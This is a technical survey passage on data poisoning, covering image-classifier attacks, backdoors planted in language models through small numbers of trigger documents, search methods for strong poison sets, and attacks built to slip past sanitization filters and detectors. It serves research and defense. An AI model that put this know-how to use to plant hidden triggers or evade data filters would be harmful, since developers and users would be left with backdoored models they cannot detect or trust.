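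The argument explains why the attack could work but doesn't guarantee that it will. The best evidence that the alignment carries over comes from Geiping and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned data and found that the average cosine stayed positive throughout training. On clean data it was positive only in the early phase, after which ordinary training worked against the attacker.

#### How well it works

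The main comparison on CIFAR-10 used ten randomly chosen cases, each with its own target, poison class and set of images to alter. For each case, the researchers made one poisoned dataset and trained eight victims on it from scratch, so each percentage below covers 80 victims. Poisons made up 1% of the data.

| Attack | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
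| Bullseye Polytope objective | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision objective | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |

When networks are trained from scratch, matching representations thus fails on the deeper ResNet-18 but works fairly well on the shallow network. However, the shallow network's poisons could change pixels by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 16 for ResNet-18. The comparison is a little unfair to MetaPoison because it was tuned for changes of up to 8 levels combined with a color shift, which these tests did not allow.

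Schwarzschild and colleagues' shared benchmark is harder. It has 100 fixed scenarios, limits pixel changes to 8 levels, and tests the poisons on architectures that the attacker may not have used. Geiping and colleagues crafted their poisons on a ResNet-18 and succeeded 45% of the time against other ResNet-18s, 36% against the fairly similar MobileNet-V2, and only 8% against VGG11, an older design. Feature collision succeeded 0%, 1% and 3% of the time against the same three architectures. Crafting on six surrogates, two of each architecture, raised success against VGG11 to 35%, but the attacker has to guess that the victim might use VGG11.

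On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the images by up to 8 levels fooled a ResNet-18 80% of the time. That figure is less reliable than the ones for CIFAR-10 because ImageNet training is slow, so the researchers trained one victim per case instead of eight. They also uploaded one poisoned dataset to a commercial service that trains models without revealing how. In five training runs, the attacker's label was the model's first choice once and among its top five every time.

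Gradient matching does not always beat the older methods. Aghakhani and colleagues cite benchmark results on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time against models trained from scratch, 12 points more than gradient matching. On CIFAR-10 in the same benchmark, Bullseye Polytope succeeded less than 3% of the time. Later tests by Xu and colleagues found the two attacks fairly close on TinyImageNet. Although Bullseye Polytope was designed for fine-tuning, a defender would have been wrong to rule it out for models trained from scratch on TinyImageNet.

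### Mislabeled points in the middle of a class

Feature collision and gradient matching are targeted attacks. For indiscriminate poisoning of linear classifiers, *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) presents a shortcut that needs no model.

Beta Poisoning searches for the region where examples of one class are most densely packed and puts poisons there with another class's label. A linear classifier can only separate two classes with a flat boundary, so it can't isolate a cluster of poisons labeled "0" in the middle of the 4s. It must either misclassify the poisons or shift the boundary and misclassify many real examples. Flipping the labels of random examples works on the same principle, but many of those examples lie in sparse areas where they do less harm.

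To measure density at a possible poison $x_p$, the attacker takes $n$ examples of the chosen class and computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_p-x_i\|^2}{h}\right),$$

where $h$ is the average distance between examples. Each example adds nearly 1 if the poison is close to it and nearly 0 if it is far away. The examples can come from a separate dataset of the same kind, so the attacker does not need the victim's training set.

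A second trick is to adjust fewer values. The attack builds each poison as a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen examples, $x_p=\sum_i\beta_i x_i$, and adjusts only the weights $\beta_i$, which give the attack its name. For MNIST, it adjusted 15 weights instead of 784 pixel values, and for CIFAR-10, 30 weights instead of 3,072.

Cinà and colleagues compared how long it takes to craft enough poisons to make up 20% of a small training set, using pairs of classes and different training settings. The bilevel attack on support vector machines comes from Biggio and colleagues (2012), and the version for logistic regression is a later adaptation.

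| Victim and data | Bilevel attack | Beta Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, MNIST | 123–168 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 261–460 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Support vector machine, CIFAR-10 | 40–116 seconds | 6–7 seconds |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 6,386–17,789 seconds | 7–9 seconds |

In the most extreme case, Beta Poisoning cut crafting time from nearly five hours to seven seconds. It did about as much damage as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when the victim used weak regularization, which lets the classifier fit its training data more closely. This is surprising because the two methods can place poison in very different locations. In a two-dimensional example, the best point under the bilevel objective was in a far corner of the plot, while Beta Poisoning put its point at the center of a class.

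However, the attack is designed only for linear classifiers, and its poisons are not disguised. Their labels are wrong, so a person checking the images might notice them, and they all end up in nearly the same place.

*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) proposes four data filters based on that clustering. The first flags any example whose average distance to its nearest neighbors is unusually small. The second flags examples that are too close to the average of the opposite class. The third groups examples by their distance to that average and flags the closest group. The fourth flags an example if the majority label among its nearest neighbors changes when the number of neighbors is doubled.

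The two threshold filters separated poisons from clean examples perfectly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the grouping filter came close. The last filter found nearly all the poisons, but around four in ten of the examples it flagged were clean. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with more varied classes, the three best filters still classified more than 99% of examples correctly.

These scores are probably near the best a defender could get. Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, which a real defender can't do without already knowing which examples are poisoned. Poisons also made up 20% of the data, and the first filter averages distances over the nearest 10% of the dataset, so a poison's neighbors could all be other poisons. If poisons made up under 10% of the data, some of those neighbors would have to be clean examples farther away. Two of the filters also require knowing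 which class the attacker chose. Gulciftci and Gursoy left attacks designed to evade the filters to future work. An attacker could try spreading the poisons out, but that would move some of them away from the densest area, where the heuristic works best.

Poisons made with gradient matching are much harder to detect. In one test, Geiping and colleagues poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10, or 2,000 of the 5,000 images in a single class. An outlier filter removed 500 images from that class, and 248 of them were poisons. Removing 500 at random would have caught about 200.

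### Influence estimates and generators

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example changed. The attacker applies the inverse-Hessian formula once, at the parameters of an already trained model, instead of training repeatedly. This local estimate is reliable only for small changes near a minimum of the training loss. Koh and Liang's influence-based attack from 2017 succeeded 57% of the time on the dog-and-fish task, where feature collision later succeeded every time.

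*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that fall between targeted and indiscriminate poisoning. The attacker wants errors on a subpopulation, meaning a group of similar inputs, and can find one by clustering a surrogate model's representations. The simplest attack adds examples from that group with the wrong label. Using influence functions made the attack more effective, and a more direct gradient method did better still.

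With 126 poisons, the attack raised the error on one CIFAR-10 subpopulation to 74% and left accuracy elsewhere about the same. The attacker needs data similar to the victim's training set and enough computing power to train a comparable model, but does not need to know the training set itself or the exact images that the model will misclassify. Jagielski and colleagues also found that gradient matching was 86% more effective when all its targets came from one subpopulation.

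In 2017, Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to generate poisons, so that the attacker doesn't have to optimize each one separately. This speeds up the outer problem but not the inner one, which takes most of the computation. Cinà and colleagues point out that training the generator still requires retraining the victim's model at every iteration.

### Easy and hard targets

Success rates for targeted attacks depend heavily on which targets the researchers choose. Shafahi and colleagues found in 2018 that their attack with 50 poisons succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes, but on 70% of those that the network had classified with the least confidence.

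Xu and colleagues (2025, revised September 2026) found a way to predict how easy a test image is to poison without running an attack. They trained 100 clean models for 40 epochs each and recorded how often the models classified each test image correctly across all epochs. Images that the models classified correctly from early on were harder to poison than images whose predicted label kept changing. For photographs of planes, gradient matching succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 hardest targets and 94% on the 50 easiest. The trained model's final confidence could not replace this measure, because the attack succeeded on 47% of one group of planes and 91% of another even though both groups had confidence above 99%.

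The gap between hard and easy targets also appears with faster attacks. Xu and colleagues tested feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, which took about a minute per attack, against victims who retrained only the last layer. They left out Convex Polytope because each attack took more than an hour. Feature collision succeeded on 1% of hard targets and 28% of easy ones, while Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 50% and 95%. Against a VGG-13 network trained from scratch, where Bullseye Polytope might be expected to fail, it never succeeded on the hard targets but worked about two-thirds of the time on the easy ones.

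This makes averages over random targets difficult to interpret, especially when there are only ten cases, as in the main tests of gradient matching. Researchers using the same code could report a strong attack or a weak one, depending on how easy their targets happened to be. Averages are also a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because an attacker who would be satisfied with any of a thousand images can pick an easy one, while one who needs a particular image misclassified has to accept its difficulty.

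The attacker can also choose the wrong label that is easiest to induce. For each wrong label, Xu and colleagues measured how large a single gradient step on a clean model had to be for the model to give the target that label. Attacks were generally harder when the required step was larger, and checking all nine wrong labels for an image took 1.3 seconds.

The predictions were less reliable on TinyImageNet, where the images that clean models found most difficult were sometimes the hardest to poison, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had too few examples of each class to learn in a stable way.

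On CIFAR-10, adding poison was an inefficient way to make up for a difficult target. In a test with ten easy and ten hard targets, gradient matching had a 70% success rate on the easy targets when it poisoned 0.1% of the training data. Its success rate on the hard targets was 73% when it poisoned 5%, fifty times as much.

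## Poisoning language models: little crafting, but costly testing

Many attacks on language models skip the compute-heavy optimization used to make image poisons. The attacker writes examples of the desired behavior, or has another model write them, and gets them into the training data. One document can contain both a trigger phrase and the response the attacker wants, so training on it directly teaches the model to connect the two. Such a document may look odd to a reader, but developers train language models on far more text than people can read.

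Writing the poison therefore takes very few resources. Attackers now spend most of their resources on getting it into the victim's data and finding out whether it works.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text taken largely from the public web, and fine-tuning then turns the model into an assistant. Researchers used to describe attacks on pretraining by the share of the data that the attacker controls. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues assumed 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker needs to control more text to reach the same share. In a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

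Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs that many poisoned documents. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also halved and doubled the amount of clean text for the two smallest models, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

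The attack aimed to plant a harmless behavior, in which the model writes gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise behaves normally. Souly and colleagues chose this behavior partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions. They used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50, the point at which the text becomes noticeably worse.

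With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

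The trigger probably explains much of this, because ordinary documents do not contain it and adding more of them does little to counteract the poison. Larger models also learn more from each example. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data.

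Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behavior, in which the model switches from English to German after a trigger. They planted it by resuming the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on.

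Fine-tuning gave similar results. In one test, Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the German backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

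The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs is constant only while the training settings stay the same. When Souly and colleagues reduced the learning rate (the size of each training step) on GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Success also depended on the order of the data, and fell to almost zero when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning and a long stretch of clean data followed. Attackers usually can't choose the order, but developers tend to shuffle their data, which helps the attacker by spreading the poison through the whole run.

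#### From gibberish to serious harm

A model that writes gibberish on command is a nuisance, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could plant a more complicated behavior during pretraining, such as making an agent take harmful actions only in certain situations. They say the number needed may grow with the complexity of the behavior. Their largest model was also far smaller than the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5.

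It is also unclear whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the safety training that follows. Souly and colleagues ran a simple imitation of safety training, fine-tuning models that had the German backdoor on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a larger set brought it close to zero on Pythia. Their task was easier than a developer's, because they knew the backdoor involved German and chose the examples accordingly, while a developer would not know what the backdoor does.

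Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that survived standard safety training, especially in larger models, but they added the backdoors by fine-tuning after pretraining.

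### Getting documents into the training data

Souly and colleagues placed the poisoned documents directly into the training set. A real attacker has to publish them somewhere and hope that a developer collects them and that no filter removes them. Documents that break off into random tokens are probably among the easier ones to filter, and Souly and colleagues left filtering to future work.

Carlini and colleagues studied this problem of access in 2023 and concluded that poisoning public web data was practical. They estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Souly and colleagues calculate that this would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open pretraining dataset. That is an upper estimate, but it is about 1,700 times the share that 250 poisoned documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

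The 2025 results therefore make access a much smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2023, at least for a simple backdoor. As datasets grow, an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents has more places to put them, whereas one who needs a fixed share of the data has to control more of the web. Access to fine-tuning data is harder to judge. Developers often buy it from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this route less.

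### Searching for the strongest poison set

Writing 250 poisoned documents takes little computation, but learning that 250 were enough and 100 were not took 72 pretraining runs. Attackers can now look up that result. But if they want to plant a different behavior, or can add only a handful of examples and must choose them well, they have to train models to test whether the attack works.

Muhamed and colleagues measured how much computation this search takes. For each of their three backdoor tasks, the attacker chooses a fixed number of examples from a pool of 800 or 900. The only certain way to judge a set is to fine-tune the model on it and test the result. In the smaller version of their benchmark, which used Llama-3-8B, this took about three minutes on one GPU. Choosing four examples from 900 gives about 27 billion possible sets, so trying them all on one GPU would take more than 150,000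 years.

The value of an example depends on which others are in the set, so an attacker can't reliably take the shortcut of scoring each example separately, for instance with influence functions, and picking the best ones. On one task, Muhamed and colleagues built a set by repeatedly testing every possible addition and keeping the best. Attack success was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the single best example also had 0% success.

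Their method, SAILS, learns to judge whole sets:

1. It fine-tunes and tests the model on 500 random sets.
2. It trains a small language model to predict from a set's text how well the attack will work.
3. This predictor scores 500,000 new sets, which takes about five minutes.
4. SAILS tests ten of them for real, eight with the best scores and two at random.
5. It adds the results to the predictor's training data, retrains it and repeats from step 3 until the allowed number of test runs is used up.

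The final choice is the set that did best in a real test, so an overrated set wastes a run but can't be chosen on its predicted score alone. Retraining the predictor matters because it is first trained only on random sets, and hardly any of those are as strong as the ones it has to rank. For the same reason, it predicts how close the model came to giving the attacker's response, rather than whether the model gave that response. On the refusal task, 82% of random sets never succeeded, so the predictor couldn't have learned from success rates how those sets differed.

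The table gives attack success on three tasks with the small benchmark. The last three methods each used 1,500 test runs.

| Method | Refuse harmless requests | Output a destructive command | Agree to harmful requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average random set | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Strongest influence method | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
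| SAILS | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

SAILS thus tripled the success of an average random set, but more than half of that gain came from testing 1,500 sets and keeping the best. Muhamed and colleagues highlight an improvement of 30 percentage points over influence methods, but they compare 1,500 runs of SAILS with ten runs of those methods. With equal numbers of runs, the difference is 21 points. The 77% figure also uses the best version of SAILS for each task. In a separate comparison of two ways of searching with the predictor, each averaged between 72% and 73% on its own.

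#### What the search costs

The 1,500 runs for one task took about 75 GPU-hours, and everything else took about one more GPU-hour. Muhamed and colleagues estimate the cost at $75–150. That is modest for an attacker, but more than ten times what MetaPoison needed to craft a set of image poisons for CIFAR-10, even though nobody had to optimize the text. Researchers need much more compute because they have to repeat the search across tasks, models and settings. The paper's experiments took between 5,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours, and preliminary work roughly doubled that.

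Each test takes more computation when training is longer. In the full version of the benchmark, one run took about 40 minutes, so 1,500 would take 1,000 GPU-hours. Muhamed and colleagues instead trained the predictor on the three-minute runs and used it to pick about ten sets for full tests. Average success was 69%, compared with 52% when they used the same amount of computation on random sets.

An attacker who can't fine-tune the victim's model could search on a different one, but sets chosen for Llama-3-8B did not transfer reliably. Muhamed and colleagues tried them on nine other models, comparing the best of ten SAILS sets with the best of ten random sets. The SAILS set did better on six of the nine models for two of the tasks and on only four for the third.

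The search also helps most when an attacker can add very few examples. Muhamed and colleagues deliberately used the smallest sets that had some success, between two and five examples in the small benchmark, because the choice of examples matters most at that size. The fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues suggest that someone who can insert a hundred may do well with whatever they write first. An attacker can add more poison instead of using more computation, but this gives a filter more to find. SAILS selects sets only for their success, not for how hard they are to detect, and Muhamed and colleagues did not test those sets against active defenses.

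#### Poisoning your own copy of a model

A demonstration in 2026 cost a similar amount. According to the Taiwanese report *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* ("The cost of AI poisoning is frighteningly low"; TechNews, 2026), Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in one hour for less than $100. Paxton-Fear lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep.

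Anyone can download an open-weight model, change its parameters and publish the altered version. This is model tampering, and its victims are the people who download the altered model. The attacker controls all the training data, chooses the settings and can keep testing until the backdoor works, whereas someone who poisons another developer's data controls only a few examples and may never see the result. The price of altering an open-weight model therefore doesn't include the cost of getting data into someone else's training run. Neither does the $75–150 for SAILS, which covers only choosing the examples.

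### Does the number of poisons matter, or their share?

The near-constant count has exceptions. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that makes a model favor a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, through fine-tuning examples that look harmless and don't mention the subject. They measured success by asking the model in 50 different ways to name its favorites.

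In this attack, the share of poisoned examples mattered. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both of which were 40% poisoned. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post on the same experiments, says this "complicates" the earlier findings about absolute counts.

A difference in triggers could explain the disagreement. Souly and colleagues' backdoors stay hidden until a rare phrase appears, and clean examples rarely show the model how to respond to that phrase. The basic version of Phantom Transfer has no trigger. It changes how the model answers ordinary questions, so every clean example may pull the model back toward its original behavior. This is only a plausible reading. The evidence that the poisoned share matters comes from one model and one subject, with datasets that differed in size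 by a factor of two. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data by a factor of 100 in fine-tuning.

The way the victim trains may also matter. Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data while keeping their chosen poison sets the same. Attack success fell to 0% when every training step used the whole dataset, but on the same data it reached up to 71% in individual runs when each step used a small batch, as is normal. Doubling the clean data roughly halves the poison's weight in every full-dataset step, but a poisoned example keeps its full weight in any small batch where it appears, however large the dataset is. A defender who tests only full-dataset training could wrongly conclude that dilution works.

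If an attack's success depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned, the attacker needs much more access. Draganov and colleagues used fully poisoned datasets unless they stated otherwise. Someone who publishes a whole dataset for others to download could do the same, but not someone who can only slip in a few hundred examples.

But the poisoned examples are very hard to filter out. Draganov and colleagues tried filters based on word frequencies and others that used a language model as a reviewer. None flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers told the reviewer which subject the attack favored and how it worked. Having another model paraphrase every answer weakened the attack but did not reliably stop it. When the attack trained GPT-4.1 Mini to favor Reagan, its success rate was 24% after paraphrasing, compared with 78% after removing a random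 tenth of the data. A classifier trained on examples of the actual poison stopped the attack for one of four subjects.

Checking the finished model worked better in the basic case. When Draganov and colleagues asked a poisoned model directly about its preferences, a second model flagged it every time, but also flagged a clean model 30% of the time. Direct questions were much less effective against a version with a trigger, which they planted using a dataset that was half clean.

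### When clean data makes a poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data helps the attacker. Their simplest experiment used a small network that already recognized handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label "7", along with correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they then put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as a 7.

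Next, they added 9,000 images of the digits 0 to 4 with no patch and correct labels. The network then classified 60.5% of the patched images as a 7, and almost none of the images without a patch. When they instead added the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the figure fell to 6.2%.

In the first training set, every 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 had both the patch and the label "7", so the network could learn to predict the label from the digit's shape and largely ignore the patch. The additional clean images had the same shapes but different labels, so only the patch could explain why the poisoned images were labeled "7". The network then learned to label patched digits as "7", including digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

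Language models behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 5,000 poisoned examples intended to make it answer in German after a trigger. The examples had no effect by themselves, but together with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, they made the model answer in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never without it. Training longer on the poisoned examples alone did not produce this behavior.

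Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as an explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the tendency of fine-tuning to keep a model close to what it was before. They act like $a$ imaginary examples that contain only the task and $c$ that contain only the trigger, all without the planted behavior.

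For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 0.76. Unrelated clean examples make no difference, because $q$ is 0. The number of poisoned examples limits $L$ to at most $1/(1+c/n_p)$, however much clean data there is. With 100 poisoned examples, that limit is about 0.06.

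The experiments mostly follow this pattern. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B began to learn the backdoor at around 500 poisoned ones. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned, the attack's success rate peaked at 59% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and was zero when none or all of them were. A share of poison that worked in a large dataset could fail in a small one. But the formula doesn't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

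So the count and share of poisoned examples are not enough to predict whether an attack will work, because what the clean data looks like also matters. If a developer tests a suspicious batch of data by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone, the batch may seem harmless until it is combined with similar clean data in the real training set. Clarke and colleagues tested the digit classifier and two small language models, but did not test pretraining.

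## How an attack is built around a known defense

Research on evasion (attacks on finished models) showed that testing a defense only on existing attacks can be misleading. Many defenses looked strong in such tests, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, broke most of the ones they examined by redesigning the attack for each defense. Often the defense had only made the model's gradient hard to follow, and the attacker could get a useful gradient another way. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that defenses for language models failed in much the same way.

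Rando, Zhang and colleagues write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that many evaluations of defenses still lack rigor, and that language models make rigor harder to achieve. With an image classifier, a tester can write the attacker's goal as a formula and use gradient descent to search for the strongest attack. Gradient descent works poorly on text because text consists of separate words, and nobody has a formula for a harmful answer. The clearest examples of poisoning built around a defense involve classifiers and regression models, where such formulas exist.

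Poisoning is harder than evasion, where the attacker can try an input on a finished model and see what happens. A poisoner has to get examples past a filter and also predict how training on the remaining data will affect the model.

### Adding the defense to the attacker's problem

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, treat the filter as a constraint on the bilevel problem. The attacker may choose any poisons, as long as all of them would pass:

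$$\max_{D_p}\ L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_p\subseteq F_\beta,\quad \beta=B(D_c\cup D_p),\quad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\,D_c\cup D_p).$$

$D_c$ is the clean data and $D_p$ is the poison. The filter has settings $\beta$, such as the average of each class, and $F_\beta$ is the region where it accepts examples. The attacker wants the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ to have a high loss on test data.

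A simple way to satisfy the constraint is to take each gradient step without it, then move any poison that has left the accepted region back to the nearest accepted point. This move, called projection, requires solving an extra optimization problem for every poison at every step. The problem is easy to solve if the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted points stays inside it.

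The condition $\beta=B(D_c\cup D_p)$ is harder to satisfy because a defender usually has no clean copy of the data, so the filter is fitted to a dataset that already contains the poison. Moving a poisoned point also slightly shifts the region the filter accepts, so a point that passed before may now fail. The attacker therefore has to alternate between improving the poisoned points against a fixed filter and refitting the filter with the new points included.

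The other approach is a penalty. The attacker gives each set of poisons a score $R$ for how suspicious it looks and maximizes

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,R(D_p),$$

where $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on separate validation data and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacker cares about damage compared with stealth. A constraint requires knowing where the filter draws the line. A penalty needs only a general idea of what looks suspicious, but it does not guarantee that any poison will pass.

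### How much damage a filter still allows

Suppose a filter removes every example farther than $r$ from the average of its class. The attacker puts all the poisons in the same direction, right at the boundary. If they make up a share $e$ of the examples that survive, they move the class average by

$$e\times r.$$

With the filter, 3% poison and $r=2$, the attacker can still move the average by 0.06. Without the filter, the attacker could move it by 30 by putting the poisoned points a thousand units away.

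If the filter measures distance from the poisoned average instead of the clean one, the attacker can place the poisons slightly farther out, because they have pulled the average toward them. This moves the average again, and the shift eventually settles at $er/(1-e)$. For 3% poison the shift is 0.062, hardly more than before. For 30% it is 0.86 instead of 0.6. An attacker with a small poison budget can therefore treat the filter as fixed and lose very little.

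The shift can be much larger than 0.06, because $r$ has to be large when examples have many features. With 5,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean example is about 71 units from the average, since the small differences in all 5,000 directions add up. The filter keeps such an example only if $r$ is about 71 or higher. The attacker can then place poisoned examples that whole distance away in a single direction. If 3% of the data is poisoned, the average moves by about 2.1 in that direction, or about twice the standard deviation of the clean data.

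### Three attacks on five filters

Koh and colleagues tested five filters that each remove the most suspicious 5% of examples in every class before training. The table shows how the attacks get past them.

| Filter | What it removes | How poisons pass |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Examples far from their class average | The attacker constrains their position |
| Slab | Examples far from their class average along the line joining the two averages | The attacker constrains their position |
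| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Many poisons share one location, or the attacker constrains their loss |
| SVD | Examples that stray from the few directions in which the data varies most | Many poisons share one location |
| k-NN | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbor | Many poisons share one location |

The last three filters depend heavily on individual examples. A poisoned example is not isolated if its five nearest neighbors are copies of it. Fifty identical examples also influence the model more than one does, so training lowers their loss. The first two filters depend on class averages, which a few poisoned examples can barely move, so the attacker has to keep the poison within those filters' boundaries.

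The victim is a support vector machine that sorts examples into two classes. The attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and can add poisoned examples equal to at most 3% of the clean data. The poisoned examples must pass whichever filter the defender uses. Koh and colleagues therefore ran each filter separately and judged an attack by its result against the filter that stopped it best.

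#### Why two points are enough

Concentrating the poison also saves computation. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, an attacker can replace any set of poisoned points with copies of two points, one per class, and produce the same trained model. The proof assumes that the filter is fixed and that the points it accepts in each class form a convex region.

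The reason is easiest to see for the support vector machine. Each poisoned point that the model has not fitted well enough adds a term proportional to its features to the gradient of the training loss. Ten such points in one class add the same total as ten copies of their average. If all ten lie in a convex region, their average does too.

Enron, a collection of emails for training spam filters, has 4,137 training examples, so a 3% budget allows about 124 poisoned examples. Each has 5,116 word counts, so optimizing all of them would involve more than 600,000 numbers. Optimizing only two points involves about 10,000 numbers and requires just two gradients and two projections per step.

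A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. Poisoned emails get similar noise from rounding, because an email can't contain a word 0.3 times. The program first finds poisons with fractional word counts and then rounds each count at random, so 0.3 becomes 1 with a probability of 30% and otherwise 0. Rounding tends to push poisons away from the class average. For example, a count of 0.5 has a square of 0.25, but after rounding to 0 or 1 its average square is 0.5. Koh and colleagues allowed for this by constraining the expected squared distance from that average after rounding. They also used each rounded poison two or three times to keep the poisons close together.

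#### The influence attack

The first attack follows the gradient of the test loss, using the inverse-Hessian formula to estimate how each poison changes the trained model. After every step, it projects the two poisons back into the region that the L2 and slab filters accept, then refits the filters. It relies on concentration alone to evade the other three filters.

On Enron, the attack raised the error from 3% to 13% with 1% poison and to 21% with 3%. An older version, which optimized the poisons separately and used naive rounding, never raised it above 10%. On Dogfish, the dog-and-fish task that feature collision also attacked, 3% poison raised the error from 1% to 8%. The attack had almost no effect on MNIST-1-7, which consists of handwritten 1s and 7s.

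Refitting the filter made little difference, as expected from the arithmetic for small budgets. When Koh and colleagues fixed the filter on clean data at the start, the attack still raised the Enron error to 18.3%. Refitting mattered much more when they used 30% poison on MNIST-1-7, where the error rose by 7.5 percentage points with refitting and only 1.1 without it. At that budget, the poisons can rotate the line between the class averages, which is the only direction the slab filter checks.

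The attack is slow because it retrains the model and solves a new Hessian problem at every step. Koh and colleagues couldn't run it on IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews, each represented by almost 90,000 word counts.

#### The KKT attack

The second attack begins by choosing the parameters that the attacker wants the trained model to have, which Koh and colleagues call decoy parameters, $\theta_d$. The attacker then only has to find poisons that would make training produce $\theta_d$, without having to predict the outcome of training.

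Training stops where the gradients cancel, so the two poisons $x_+$ and $x_-$ must satisfy

$$g_{\text{clean}}(\theta_d)+\epsilon_+\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_d;x_+,+1)+\epsilon_-\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_d;x_-,-1)=0.$$

This equation is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker condition for a minimum, which gives the attack its name. The first term is the gradient of the loss on the clean data at the decoy parameters, which the attacker computes once. The weights $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ are the amounts of poison in the two classes. For a support vector machine, the problem is convex once the weights are fixed, so a standard solver can find the best poisons. The attack tries seven ways of dividing the poison between the classes. It does not need the inverse Hessian.

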